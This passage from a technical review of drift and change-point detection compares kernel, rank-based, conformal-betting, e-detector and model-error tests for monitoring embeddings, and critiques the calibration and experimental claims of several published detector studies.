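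NEWMA keeps two moving averages of these features, one of which gives more weight to recent embeddings. After a change, this fast average moves sooner than the slow one, and NEWMA raises an alarm if the gap between them is large enough. This requires no stored reference sample, but the gap closes again as the slow average catches up. If the averages retain 90 and 99 per cent of their old value at each step, the gap peaks at 71 per cent of the shift after 25 embeddings and falls to 5 per cent after 300. If a change is too weak to trigger an alarm before the gap closes, the slow average absorbs it, as any updated reference would.

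Jiang and Bodenham's detector monitors the squared length of a single moving average. With a Gaussian kernel, this length depends on how spread out the embeddings are but not on where they lie. A pure shift of the mean therefore changes this length only while the average still mixes old and new embeddings.

The table also includes two detectors that test several candidate change points at once, Online RFF MMD and MMDEW.

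| Detector | What it compares | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel CUSUM | Two new embeddings with two reference embeddings | Reference sample |
| Scan B-statistic | Latest block with several reference blocks | The blocks |
| Online kernel CUSUM | Latest blocks of many lengths with reference blocks | Blocks of the greatest length |
| NEWMA | A fast moving average with a slow one | Two averages of features |
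| Online RFF MMD | Data before and after candidate change points at doubling distances | Sums of features |
| MMDEW | Data before and after candidate change points, in windows of growing length | Summaries that grow with the logarithm of the stream's length |

All of these depend on the bandwidth γ. In the example, raising γ from 1 to 10 reduces MMD² from 0.355 to 0.00007, while the standard deviation of g in the nominal regime falls only from 0.86 to 0.02. A kernel this wide detects little besides changes in the mean. A very narrow one gives nearly all pairs of embeddings a similarity close to zero. The usual compromise, the median heuristic, sets γ² to half the median squared distance between reference embeddings. That width suits changes as large as the typical distance between embeddings. A drift in a few of 768 coordinates hardly alters those distances, so kernel tests lose sensitivity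 in high dimensions too.

Kernel tests do not require normally distributed data, but their thresholds generally still depend on the distribution before the change, and the standard guarantees assume independent embeddings. Jiang and Bodenham calibrated every detector in their comparison by simulation, and none was the fastest at detecting every kind of change. Even with a characteristic kernel, a test cannot use information that the encoder has discarded.

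### Ranks and regions of equal probability

Using ranks removes the dependence on the nominal distribution. Suppose the monitor reduces each embedding to one number. If the embeddings are independent and nothing has changed, the newest of n numbers is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n. This is true for any continuous distribution, so a threshold simulated once is valid for all of them. The skewed data that gave 22 times too many false alarms with windows of five would cause no excess in a rank-based test.

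A rank ignores how far a value lies from the others, so the largest of 100 values has the same rank whether it exceeds the second largest by a little or by a factor of ten. Embeddings are also harder to rank because vectors with several coordinates have no single natural order, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. An operator could rank embeddings by their distance from the reference mean or by data depth, which measures how central a point is. Ranking by distance would miss the same changes that D-CDT misses, including the loss of one of the clinic's two scanners.

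Another way to use ranks is to divide the space into regions and count how many embeddings fall into each. A regular grid is impractical because its number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, as *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (2020) notes. Splitting each of 64 coordinates in two produces about 18 quintillion cells.

The QuantTree algorithm divides the space into a fixed number of regions, K, in any dimension, each holding 1/K of the reference sample. To form a region, it picks a coordinate and cuts off the points with the largest or smallest values, then repeats this on the remaining points. Each cut depends only on the ranks of the reference values, so the false-alarm rate is the same for every continuous nominal distribution, as it is for a rank test on single numbers.

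*Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) describes a sequential version with K = 16 regions and a sliding window of W = 256 observations. About 16 observations should fall into each region. If yᵢ is the actual number in region i, the test raises an alarm when

Σ (yᵢ − W/K)² / (W/K)

exceeds a threshold. For a single nominal window, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 15 degrees of freedom. If a drift doubles the probability of one region at the equal expense of the others, the expected value rises from 15 to 32. The 5 per cent threshold for a single window is 25.

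With a reference sample of 1,000 embeddings, the true probabilities of the regions differ somewhat from 1/16, which raises the expected nominal value from 15 to about 19. This excess is the same for every continuous nominal distribution, so one simulation can account for it, provided the simulation draws a new reference sample for each stream and reproduces the overlap between successive windows.

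Sixteen regions require only 15 cuts, so the test uses at most 15 of the 64 coordinates. It cannot detect drift in the other coordinates unless they are correlated with the ones it cuts, and it cannot detect embeddings that move within a region. Finer regions reduce this problem but need longer windows to keep the counts from becoming too small. Like kernel tests, tests based on ranks or regions assume that embeddings are independent.

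### Testing by betting

Rank tests can also provide the much stronger guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below α. They do this by letting an imaginary gambler bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich.

The hypothesis is that the stream is exchangeable, meaning that reordering it does not change its joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but not for a stream with a change point, because an embedding from after the change would stand out if moved to the beginning.

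Ho and Wechsler (2012), in *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream by Testing Exchangeability*, describe a test of this kind. Each observation receives a strangeness score a, which for embeddings could be the distance from the reference mean. The conformal p-value of the n-th observation is its rank among all scores so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

pₙ = (#{i : aᵢ > aₙ} + u · #{i : aᵢ = aₙ}) / n.

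The random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform. After a change that makes observations stranger, small p-values become more common.

The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at every step by ε · p^(ε−1), where p is that step's p-value and ε is between 0 and 1. When p is uniform, this multiplier averages exactly 1, so the game is fair and the capital is a test martingale. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that the gambler can use only the p-values because, under exchangeability, a martingale based on the full data stays constant and so can never accumulate evidence.

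By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Suppose α is 5 per cent and the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected capital in a fair game cannot exceed the initial 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however long the game runs.

In this invented example, ε is 0.5, so the multiplier is 1/(2√p). The monitor holds 1,000 reference scores when betting starts, and drift begins with the third new embedding.

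| New embedding | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 2 | 15.6 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 39.1 |

The capital passes 20 at the sixth embedding, the fourth after the change. Ho and Wechsler use a more cautious bet, with ε = 0.92. The capital then grows whenever p is below 0.353, but even a p-value of 0.01 increases it by only a third.

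Ville's threshold is slightly higher than necessary. For one conformal test at the 5 per cent level, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) estimates that a threshold of 18.7 would be enough instead of 20, or 11.2 if monitoring stops after 200 observations.

### The delay under a permanent guarantee

In a fair game, the gambler's average capital stays at 1, but the capital usually shrinks. With ε = 0.5, its logarithm falls by 0.19 per nominal embedding on average, so after 1,000 nominal embeddings the capital is typically around e⁻¹⁹³. Even if every later p-value were 0.04, the gambler would need 211 embeddings to get back to 1. The CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

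The evidence for a change weakens as changed embeddings accumulate, because they no longer look strange compared with everything seen so far and the p-values move back towards uniform. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the detection delay of the standard conformal test grows in proportion to the time of the change.

They solve this by starting a new gambler at every time step. The initial stakes add up to at most 1, so the permanent guarantee still holds for the total capital. A gambler who starts near the change has no old losses to recover. But the stakes must shrink over time, so a gambler who starts at time τ has roughly 1/τ and must first multiply it by τ, which takes about log(τ)/D observations, where D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for late change points, no test with the same guarantee can do better to first order. In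 their simulation of a mean shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting shortened the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest change they tried.

Reaching log(τ)/D requires scores that approach the likelihood ratio, which the method learns from the stream. A fixed score, such as the distance from the reference mean, generally discards some of the evidence. The optimality result doesn't cover changes soon after monitoring begins, when there are few nominal embeddings for comparison.

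### E-detectors and the average run length

An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can give every new gambler a full unit of capital. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop this into a general method. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic M that satisfies

E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T]

for every stopping rule T. If the alarm sounds when M reaches γ, then γ ≤ E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T], so the average run length is at least γ. The simplest e-detector is M_t = L_t(M_{t−1} + 1), where L_t is the multiplier of a fair bet. One unit enters the game at each step, so the expected total never exceeds the number of steps. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion, with the bet in place of the likelihood ratio.

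The CUSUM version is M_t = L_t · max(M_{t−1}, 1). In the betting example, ten consecutive embeddings with p-values of 0.04 would raise M_t from 1 to 5,000, no matter how long the stream had run before drift began.

E-detectors do not require independent data or a known nominal distribution. Shin and colleagues apply one to the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018 to detect an improvement in the difference between the team's score and its opponent's. They assume only that this difference stays within 80 points and averages at most −1 before the change. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 games, without any simulation. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. An operator could apply the same method to any bounded summary of an embedding, such as its cosine similarity to the reference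 mean, but would detect only changes in that summary's average.

Since the best bet depends on the unknown change, Shin and colleagues average several e-detectors with different bets. The average is also an e-detector. With ten equally weighted bets, the best one has to grow ten times as large to cross the threshold alone, which takes another log(10) ≈ 2.3 nats of evidence. The 2022 survey *Sequential change-point detection* notes that the number of bets needed depends on the threshold and on how far apart the nominal and changed distributions are.

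Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that older conformal tests can have a detection delay of order √γ, where γ is the run length, while their own achieve log(γ)/D. When γ is one million, √γ is 1,000 and log(γ) is 13.8. Their tests also satisfy Ramdas's limit on early false alarms.

The conformal tests still depend on exchangeability. Correlated video frames or a daily cycle in the patients can make the capital grow without any lasting change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a less obvious case, in which the scores come from the monitored model itself and the model keeps adapting while in use. Its updates can change the scores even if the inputs stay the same. E-detectors such as the one for basketball results do not require exchangeability, but they need another assumption, such as a bound on the nominal mean.

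### Monitoring a model's error

In *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams Leveraging Unsupervised Model Errors*, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026) replace the embedding with a single number, the error of a model trained only on nominal data. The model predicts the next observation or reconstructs the current one, and its error should grow when the data change. Unlike most tests of a deployed model's own risk, this method needs no labels. A good predictor also reduces the problem of correlated data.

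Let e_t be the squared error, clipped to the range from −C to C so that one extreme value cannot dominate. Let μ and σ² be its nominal mean and variance. The test computes

φ_t = (e_t − μ)² − σ²

and accumulates it with a CUSUM of slack c.

φ_t has expected value zero before a change. After a change to mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², its expected value is (σ₁² − σ²) + (μ₁ − μ)², so a larger variance or a shifted mean increases it.

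Clipping makes φ_t bounded, which allows a guarantee without knowledge of the error's distribution. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos prove that the threshold

h = 2C⁴ · log(ARL) / c

gives at least the chosen average run length. Their proof uses the exponential argument again, with a value of θ that works for any increments in a range of width 4C² with mean −c. The expected delay is at most h/ν plus a constant, where ν is the average increment after the change. Independence is not necessary for the run-length guarantee. It is enough that φ_t has expected value zero given the past.

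In the main experiment, a simulated object flies along a steady helix and switches to an accelerating spiral at step 50. With a target run length of 5,000 steps, the test detected the change in all 1,000 simulations, with no early alarms and an average delay of 20.5 steps. On recorded network traffic, it detected attacks after 18.5 steps on average, with early alarms in 1.2 per cent of runs. For a switch between two chaotic systems, the delay was 24.5 steps, with early alarms in 2.5 per cent of runs, and the test missed no changes in either of these experiments.

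In the flight experiment, the new test had only a small advantage over a well-tuned kernel test. The Scan B-statistic, applied to the same model errors, took 20.6 steps to detect a change and missed 0.5 per cent of changes with blocks of 10, but took 44.5 steps and missed 3.3 per cent with blocks of 5. The main benefit of the new test is therefore that it has no block length to tune. On the network traffic, the same CUSUM missed 33 per cent of attacks when applied to the Mahalanobis distance of each raw observation. This supports using a model's errors instead of raw distances, but the experiment did not include window means of learned embeddings, so it does not show how the new test compares with R-CDT.

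The reported delays are too short for the threshold in the theorem. The experiments set c to 0.4C, so a run length of 5,000 requires h = 42.6C³. Squared errors cannot be negative, so φ_t is at most C² and the sum can rise by at most C² − 0.4C per step. Reaching h would take at least 68 steps for any value of C, so the flight experiment appears to have used a lower threshold. A lower threshold could still have a guarantee. Because the clipped errors lie between 0 and C, the increments span a range of C² rather than 4C², and the same proof works with a threshold 16 times lower.

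The test relies on drift making the model's errors larger or more variable, and Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos acknowledge that it misses changes that lower the errors. Suppose the nominal errors have mean 1 and variance 1, and a broken camera starts sending blank images that the model reconstructs perfectly. Every error is then 0, so φ_t = (0 − 1)² − 1 = 0. The test subtracts the slack from this value, so the sum never rises.

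The proofs also treat μ and σ² as known. In practice, they are estimated from a finite sample, and Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos leave the effect of the estimation error to future work. The slack is again a safety margin, here against underestimating σ² by up to c.

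## Simulated streams with a known change

A test's guarantees about false alarms and delay are easiest to check on a stream whose change point the experimenter has chosen. The experimenter usually starts with labelled data, such as drawings of letters. They sample items at random from one class, switch to another class at a set time, and record when the test raises alarms. Many repetitions give an average run length and an average delay to compare with the theoretical values.

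Random draws make the observations independent and keep the nominal distribution exactly constant, which favours the test. A test that raises too many false alarms under these conditions is poorly calibrated, but one that passes may still fail on several X-rays of the same patient, on daily cycles, or on nominal inputs that the collection doesn't contain. The switch is also usually abrupt and large, since one whole class replaces another. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow drift, and none about whether a detected change would harm the model.

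### Promised and measured false-alarm rates

In 2017, Zambon and colleagues ran their central-limit test on six such streams. Four used letters drawn as graphs, with strokes as edges and stroke ends as vertices, and the other two used molecules. The reference sample had 1,000 graphs, and they chose thresholds meant to give an average run length of 200 windows. Each stream lasted 4,000 windows and changed after 2,400, so a well-calibrated test would raise about 12 false alarms before the change. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

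On the letters, the measured average run length was between 163 and 205 windows for windows of 5 or 25 graphs, which is close to the target. With windows of 125 graphs it was between 238 and 305, but single repetitions varied widely. In one experiment, 95 per cent of them fell between 61 and 1,148 windows. Chance alone would give a range of roughly 125 to 400, because each repetition averages over about 12 alarms. The error in the reference mean probably explains the rest of the spread. This error stays the same throughout a stream, and it accounts for 11 per cent of the variance of the monitored difference when windows have 125 graphs, compared with 2 per cent when they have 25. As in the charts that Gandy and Kvaløy studied, a few reference samples that happen to give long runs can then raise the average.

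The test was badly calibrated on the Mutagenicity data, where the stream switches from harmless molecules to ones that cause mutations. With four prototypes, the average run length was 37 windows for windows of 5 molecules, 52 for windows of 25, and 153 for windows of 125. At the shortest length, a false alarm came every 185 molecules instead of every 1,000. Longer windows helped, so the likely cause is non-normal window means, since an error in the reference mean would have done more harm in longer windows. A few molecules far from all the others, like the rare X-rays of children in the earlier example, would be enough to make the means non-normal.

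Kraevskiy and Prokhorov measured much larger excesses in 2026. They compared four detectors on three artificial changes in two dimensions and on a switch from handwritten zeros to ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Their own method trains an encoder to turn nominal data into standard normal vectors, then monitors the MMD between each window and the standard normal distribution. The first alternative computes the MMD on the raw data. The second uses the same encoder but monitors only the mean of the encoded vectors. The third feeds Hotelling's T² for each window into a CUSUM and is closely related to the central-limit test. Each detector was meant to have at most a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm over the whole stream. The table gives the share of 1,000 trials in which each one did.

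| Change | Their method | MMD on raw data | Mean only | Hotelling with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters rotate by 90 degrees | 1.9% | 32.0% | 24.1% | 67.0% |
| Four clusters merge into one | 2.9% | 44.3% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| A round cloud becomes a ring | 1.8% | 31.7% | 23.2% | 57.0% |
| Handwritten 0 becomes 1 | 16.5–18.7% | 18.5% | 50.9% | 98.7% |

The change came at a random time, so on average only half of the monitored stream was nominal. A detector that used exactly its budget would have a rate of about 2.5 per cent, and their method came close to this on the artificial data.

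The mean-only detector has a zero in the table because it never raised an alarm when the four clusters merged, so it missed the change in every trial. The merged cluster has the same mean as the original four, and the pilot estimate of the drift's strength, which is used to set the alarm rule, was negative.

### Why Hotelling's test failed so badly

The normal approximation cannot be the only cause of the false alarms, although Kraevskiy and Prokhorov attribute them to it. They argue that the average of 25 observations is not close enough to normal when the nominal data form two clusters. In the third experiment, however, the nominal data follow a standard normal distribution, so window means are exactly normal, yet the test still raised false alarms in 57 per cent of trials.

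The reference sample offers a better explanation. It contained only 25 observations, as many as the window it was compared with (20 in the MNIST experiment). The statistic was

T = n · Σ (x̄_j − μ̂_j)² / σ̂_j²,

where n is the window size, x̄_j is the window's mean in coordinate j, and μ̂_j and σ̂_j² are the mean and variance estimated from the reference sample. This formula treats μ̂ as exact, which doubles the nominal average of T when the reference sample is as short as the window. Dividing by an estimated variance adds another 9 per cent. With two coordinates, T therefore averages about 4.4 in the nominal regime, while the chi-squared distribution used to set the threshold has an average of 2.

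The slack was also 2, which left no margin above the assumed average, so the running sum rose by about 2.4 per window even though nothing had changed. With the 256-pixel MNIST images, the same calculation for normal data gives an average of about 570 and a slack of 256, so an alarm is almost certain within the first few windows.

Overlapping windows may be a third cause. In the experiments on artificial data, the main method's window moved forward one observation at a time, but the threshold for Hotelling's test came from a simulation with independent values. If Hotelling's test used the same overlapping windows, the dependence between them would have added false alarms.

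These results are evidence against using short reference samples and a slack without a margin. They apply much less to the test of Zambon and colleagues, which includes the error of the reference mean in its covariance, sets the slack above the nominal average, and had 1,000 reference graphs. Hotelling's low miss rates, between 0 and 3.1 per cent, don't count in its favour, because in most trials it had raised a false alarm before the change occurred.

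The comparison also gave the methods unequal amounts of nominal data. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov restricted the raw-data MMD and Hotelling's test to the 25 reference observations, while the encoder in their own method learned from batches of 32 nominal series with 256 observations each, or 8,192 observations per training step. An operator with that much nominal data could have given Hotelling's test a far better reference.

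Even so, their method exceeded its budget on MNIST by a factor of more than three. The two figures in the table come from two ways of running the encoder. The method's threshold is exact in theory, but only if the encoder maps nominal images to standard normal vectors. The encoded zeros had an average variance of 0.845 per coordinate instead of 1, and this difference counts as evidence of a change in a test calibrated for a variance of 1. With a learned encoder, calibration therefore depends on how the network is trained.

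### A fixed threshold on tabular data

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift on US census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. The data are tabular rather than embeddings, but the experiment includes the population stability index (PSI), a drift detector that many companies use. PSI sorts a feature's values into ten bins and sums (a − b) · log(a/b) over the bins, where a and b are a bin's shares of the new batch and of the reference. By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as drift.

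With batches of 50 records, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records it did so on 29 days, with 200 on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more on none. The conventional threshold of 0.2 is the same for every batch size, but chance differences shrink as batches grow. For a batch of 50, chance alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will nearly always exceed the threshold.

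A detector can also raise fewer false alarms than its significance level implies. An MMD test at the 5 per cent level should have raised a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days out of 30, but the average was at most 0.4. The test then missed every drift that Singh introduced, including one that shifted ages by 20 years. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of each feature separately, raised an alarm on 90 per cent of the days affected by that shift.

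The paper also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms. Its printed results do not support this, because the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical for every detector and batch size.

### Longer windows and the unit of the run length

Zambon and colleagues define the detection rate unusually, as the share of repetitions in which the average gap between alarms was shorter after the change than before. A test that did not respond to the change would therefore score about 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that alarms usually became rarer.

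The table shows one of the letter experiments, in which the stream changes from the letters A, E, F, H and I to K, L, M, N and T. The test used four prototypes. The gap columns give the published figures, converted from windows to graphs.

| Window size | Detection rate | Promised gap between false alarms | Measured gap before the change | Measured gap after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 1,000 graphs | 875 graphs | 2,055 graphs |
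| 25 | 0.97 | 5,000 graphs | 4,575 graphs | 1,025 graphs |
| 125 | 1.00 | 25,000 graphs | 38,125 graphs | 250 graphs |

All three rows have the same target of 200 windows, but this target allows 25 times as many false alarms per graph with windows of 5 as with windows of 125. The longest windows produced the fewest false alarms and, despite the stricter limit, also needed the fewest graphs to detect the change. With windows of 5, alarms became rarer after the switch, which would happen if the change in the mean was too small to accumulate and the new letters' embeddings were less spread out.

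Using more prototypes also improved detection. In another experiment that replaced two of four letters, the detection rate with windows of 25 was 0.50 with one prototype (no better than chance), 0.79 with four, and 0.98 with eight.

On Mutagenicity, the detection rate rose from 0.05 to 0.80 and then 0.98 as windows grew. With windows of 25, 80 per cent of the repetitions counted as detections even though the average gap between alarms was 52 windows before the change and 53 after it, which shows how lenient the measure is. A few repetitions with very long gaps raised the average after the change. An operator could not have told whether an alarm from this test was false.

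### When a simple feature works better

Zambon and colleagues also ran similar CUSUM tests on two simple properties of the graphs, edge density (the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges) and the spectral gap (a number calculated from the pattern of connections).

On the stream in which two of four letters changed, edge density had a detection rate of 1.00 and a delay of 5 graphs. The central-limit test matched that rate only with eight prototypes and windows of 125 graphs, and its delay was two windows, or 250 graphs. When two of five letters disappeared and nothing replaced them, the delay was 32 graphs for edge density and about 700 for the central-limit test.

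Part of this advantage comes from measuring the target run length in windows rather than graphs. The tests on simple features treated each graph as its own window, so a target of 200 windows allowed them one false alarm every 200 graphs. The central-limit test used windows of 125 graphs, so the same target allowed it only one every 25,000 graphs. However, delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. Holding the edge-density test to the stricter limit would roughly double its delay, to about 10 graphs, still far less than 250.

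Neither simple feature worked on every stream. Edge density scored 0.18 on the switch between two sets of five letters, where the spectral gap scored 1.00. The spectral gap scored 0.13 and 0.08 on the two streams where edge density did well. On Mutagenicity, the two features scored 0.23 and 0.03. The central-limit test was the only one that reached a high rate on all six streams, provided its settings suited the data. An operator who knows which property is likely to change can detect the change faster by monitoring that property directly, and can use the general test for other changes.

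### The run-length AUC

In 2018, Grattarola and colleagues used a different measure for D-CDT and R-CDT, the run-length AUC. A run length is the time between consecutive alarms, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run from before the change is longer than a randomly chosen run from after it. A value of 1 means that every run before the change was longer than every run after it, and 0.5 means that neither group tended to have longer runs. A value below 0.5 means that the test raised alarms less often after the change than before.

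The AUC compares only the order of the run lengths. If a test with a specified run length of 100 windows raised an alarm every 10 windows before the change and every 5 after it, its AUC would be a perfect 1. The AUC therefore cannot confirm that the false-alarm rate was as specified, and it does not measure the detection delay.

Each synthetic graph connects seven points in the plane by triangles. The points are the same in every graph except for random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. At the change, each point moves in a random direction by a distance that depends on the class. The table compares the older test of Zambon and colleagues with R-CDT on three curved and flat spaces. R-CDT here uses the encoder with a fixed formula in place of a discriminator.

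| Class | Typical shift of each point | R-CDT on three spaces | Older test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Class 8 provides the best evidence for the learned embeddings. Its points move by about 0.6 standard deviations, and R-CDT separates the periods before and after the change almost perfectly, while the older test performs close to chance.

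Grattarola and colleagues also take the last row as evidence that R-CDT can detect shifts of a few thousandths. This is hard to believe, because each window held five graphs, which provide only about 0.0004 nats of evidence for so small a shift. The 2,000 windows after the change provide 0.7 nats in total, but a test with one false alarm per 100 windows needs about 4.6 nats, even if it was designed for this exact change.

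The scores also make chance, or some feature of the streams unrelated to the shift, a more plausible explanation for the AUC of 0.70 than real sensitivity. From class 10 to class 20, the shift shrinks by a factor of 58, but the AUC hardly changes. The same test with the other encoder, which was trained against a discriminator, scored between 0.20 and 0.42 on these classes. Each stream contained only about 20 nominal run lengths, and with 20 runs on each side, an AUC between 0.32 and 0.68 is compatible with no change.

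### Epileptic seizures

The same paper applies the tests to recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of dogs and human patients. Each one-second clip becomes a graph whose vertices are the electrodes and whose edges show how strongly their signals are correlated. For seven subjects, the stream switches from clips between seizures to clips during one. For the other three, it switches to clips from the period before a seizure, which is a subtler change.

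R-CDT on the three spaces had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 for six of the seven seizure subjects, while the older test scored between 0.74 and 0.92 for the same six. The older test scored higher on the seventh subject (0.88 against 0.74) and on two of the three subjects in the prediction task. The clearest failure was on one of those two, a dog labelled P2, for which the older test scored 0.84, R-CDT scored 0.51, and D-CDT on the three spaces scored 0.19.

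Grattarola and colleagues found that the encoder placed P2's pre-seizure clips close to the mean of the nominal embeddings. R-CDT would probably miss such a collapse. D-CDT should have detected it, but its AUC on P2 was below 0.5 in every configuration with these graphs, and the paper does not explain why. The older test does not use a learned encoder, so this kind of collapse cannot occur in it.

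The ranking also depends on how the graphs are built. When the edges represented which signal leads the other in time, rather than the correlation between them, the older test performed better for five of the ten subjects.

The small number of clips is another reason for caution. P1, another of the three prediction subjects, had only 500 nominal clips, and Grattarola and colleagues used them for both a training stream of 5,000 graphs and a test stream with 10,000 nominal graphs. The encoder may therefore have been trained on most of the nominal clips but on none from before or during a seizure. Part of the measured difference could then be between clips used in training and clips that were not, and a new nominal recording might also cause alarms.

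### Video frames in random order

For their third application, Grattarola and colleagues used 25-joint skeletons extracted from videos of two people. The stream switched from hugging to punching. Consecutive frames are strongly correlated, so they shuffled the frames to restore independence. They took the training and test streams from separate recordings of the same actions.

R-CDT reached an AUC of 0.999 and raised an alarm an average of 1.04 windows after the punching began. D-CDT reached 0.965 and took 3.27 windows.

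These delays would not hold for a live camera. Each window contained about 27 frames in random order, showing many different pairs of people at different moments, so their average represented hugging in general. On a live camera, 27 consecutive frames would cover less than a second of a single hug, and their average would mostly reflect who is hugging and in what position. The chi-squared threshold would then be far too low.

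Grattarola and colleagues argue that shuffling is equivalent to recording frames less often, until consecutive ones are independent. Shuffling is a fair way to save data in an experiment, but it hides how long detection would take in practice. If only one frame per two-second clip is independent of the others, filling a window of 27 frames takes nearly a minute, and the fight may be over by then.

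### Kernel detectors at the same run length

Delays are comparable only between detectors that raise false alarms equally often. Jiang and Bodenham therefore tuned four kernel detectors by simulation until each had an average run length of 500 observations, give or take 40. The data were simulated vectors with 20 independent, standard normal coordinates, not learned embeddings. Each detector had 50 observations to settle, and the change came after 100 observations. The table gives the average delay in observations and, in brackets, the share of streams with a false alarm before the change.

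| Change in all 20 coordinates | Adaptive detector of Jiang and Bodenham | NEWMA | Online RFF MMD | MMDEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 1 | 9.1 (5%) | 764 (41%) | 4.1 (9%) | 179 (14%) |
| Mean falls by 4 | 3.4 (7%) | 72 (41%) | 1.0 (11%) | 1.0 (16%) |
| Variance falls to 0.3 | 12.7 (6%) | 861 (39%) | 25.0 (11%) | 671 (17%) |
| Variance rises to 2.5 | 6.3 (6%) | 808 (38%) | 4.6 (9%) | 2.1 (10%) |

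MMDEW responded within about two observations to the two changes that moved the data far outwards, but needed hundreds for the other two. The adaptive detector was the fastest only when the variance fell, but its delay never exceeded 13 observations.

The figures in brackets show that an equal average run length does not guarantee a similar rate of early false alarms. If false alarms came at a constant rate of one per 500 observations, at most 18 per cent of streams would have one within the first 100. NEWMA raised one that early in about 40 per cent of streams. These early alarms lower the average run length, so the remaining streams must run for a long time without an alarm for the average to reach 500. This is why NEWMA's delay can exceed its average run length. Ramdas's additional condition, under which at most 20 per cent of streams may have a false alarm by observation 100, would have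 ruled out this version of NEWMA.

All four changes are also very large. When the mean of all 20 coordinates rises by one standard deviation, each observation supplies 10 nats of evidence and a run length of 500 requires only 6.2, so someone who knew what to look for could usually detect the change from the first observation. The detectors differ more on subtler changes. Jiang and Bodenham ran further simulations with 250 reference observations. Their detector was considerably faster than the others, including the Scan B-statistic and the online kernel CUSUM, when the variance of only 5 of the 20 coordinates was reduced. MMDEW was generally the fastest when the data changed to a mixture of normal distributions. For moderate and large shifts of the mean, most detectors needed fewer than 10 observations.

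They also tested the four detectors from the table on 28 recorded series, including exchange rates and passenger numbers, in which several people had marked the changes they saw. The score combined the share of alarms within five observations of a marked change with the share of marked changes the detector found. The adaptive detector had or tied for the best score on 17 series, compared with 14 for MMDEW, 10 for NEWMA and 8 for Online RFF MMD. However, for each series they reported the parameter setting that scored highest on that series. An operator has to choose the settings before the change happens, so scores in practice would probably be lower.

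## Experiments on embeddings from image and text networks

The choice of which vector to monitor can matter more than the choice of test. An operator can monitor a hidden layer of the trained classifier, usually the last before the output, or the softmax output, which is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to its classes. The operator can also run the inputs through a separate, general-purpose encoder and monitor its output.

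### Hidden layers and output probabilities

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the main options on small images: handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotations and missing classes, and tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5 per cent significance level. The vectors included raw pixels, 32 principal components, 32 numbers from an autoencoder, and the ten softmax outputs of a ResNet-18 classifier.

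The softmax outputs did best with ten separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, one per class, and a Bonferroni correction. This combination detected 47 per cent of the shifts from 100 images and 70 per cent from 1,000, compared with 36 and 54 per cent for raw pixels. The ranking changed with a single MMD test on the whole vector. An untrained autoencoder detected 43 per cent of the shifts from 100 images, compared with 35 per cent for the softmax outputs.

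These averages cover very different shifts. When moderately distorted zeros replaced the full range of classes, the tests on softmax outputs needed 20 images to detect the shift. When images of one class were removed, they detected the shift in 7 per cent of trials with 100 images and 70 per cent with 10,000. For mild noise, the rate was 10 per cent even with 10,000 images. Each figure comes from about 30 trials, so 10 per cent means three alarms, and one or two would be expected with no shift at all.

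The tests also raised an alarm on MNIST's split into training and test images, which is supposedly random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set have a more open shape. The difference does not harm the classifier, but a monitor that used training images as its reference sample would report it as drift.

Later work on medical images found that tests on softmax outputs can miss some changes almost entirely. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, studied ResNet-50 networks for chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They projected the last-layer outputs of several encoders onto 32 principal components, applied an MMD test, and compared the results with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the diagnostic classifier's outputs.

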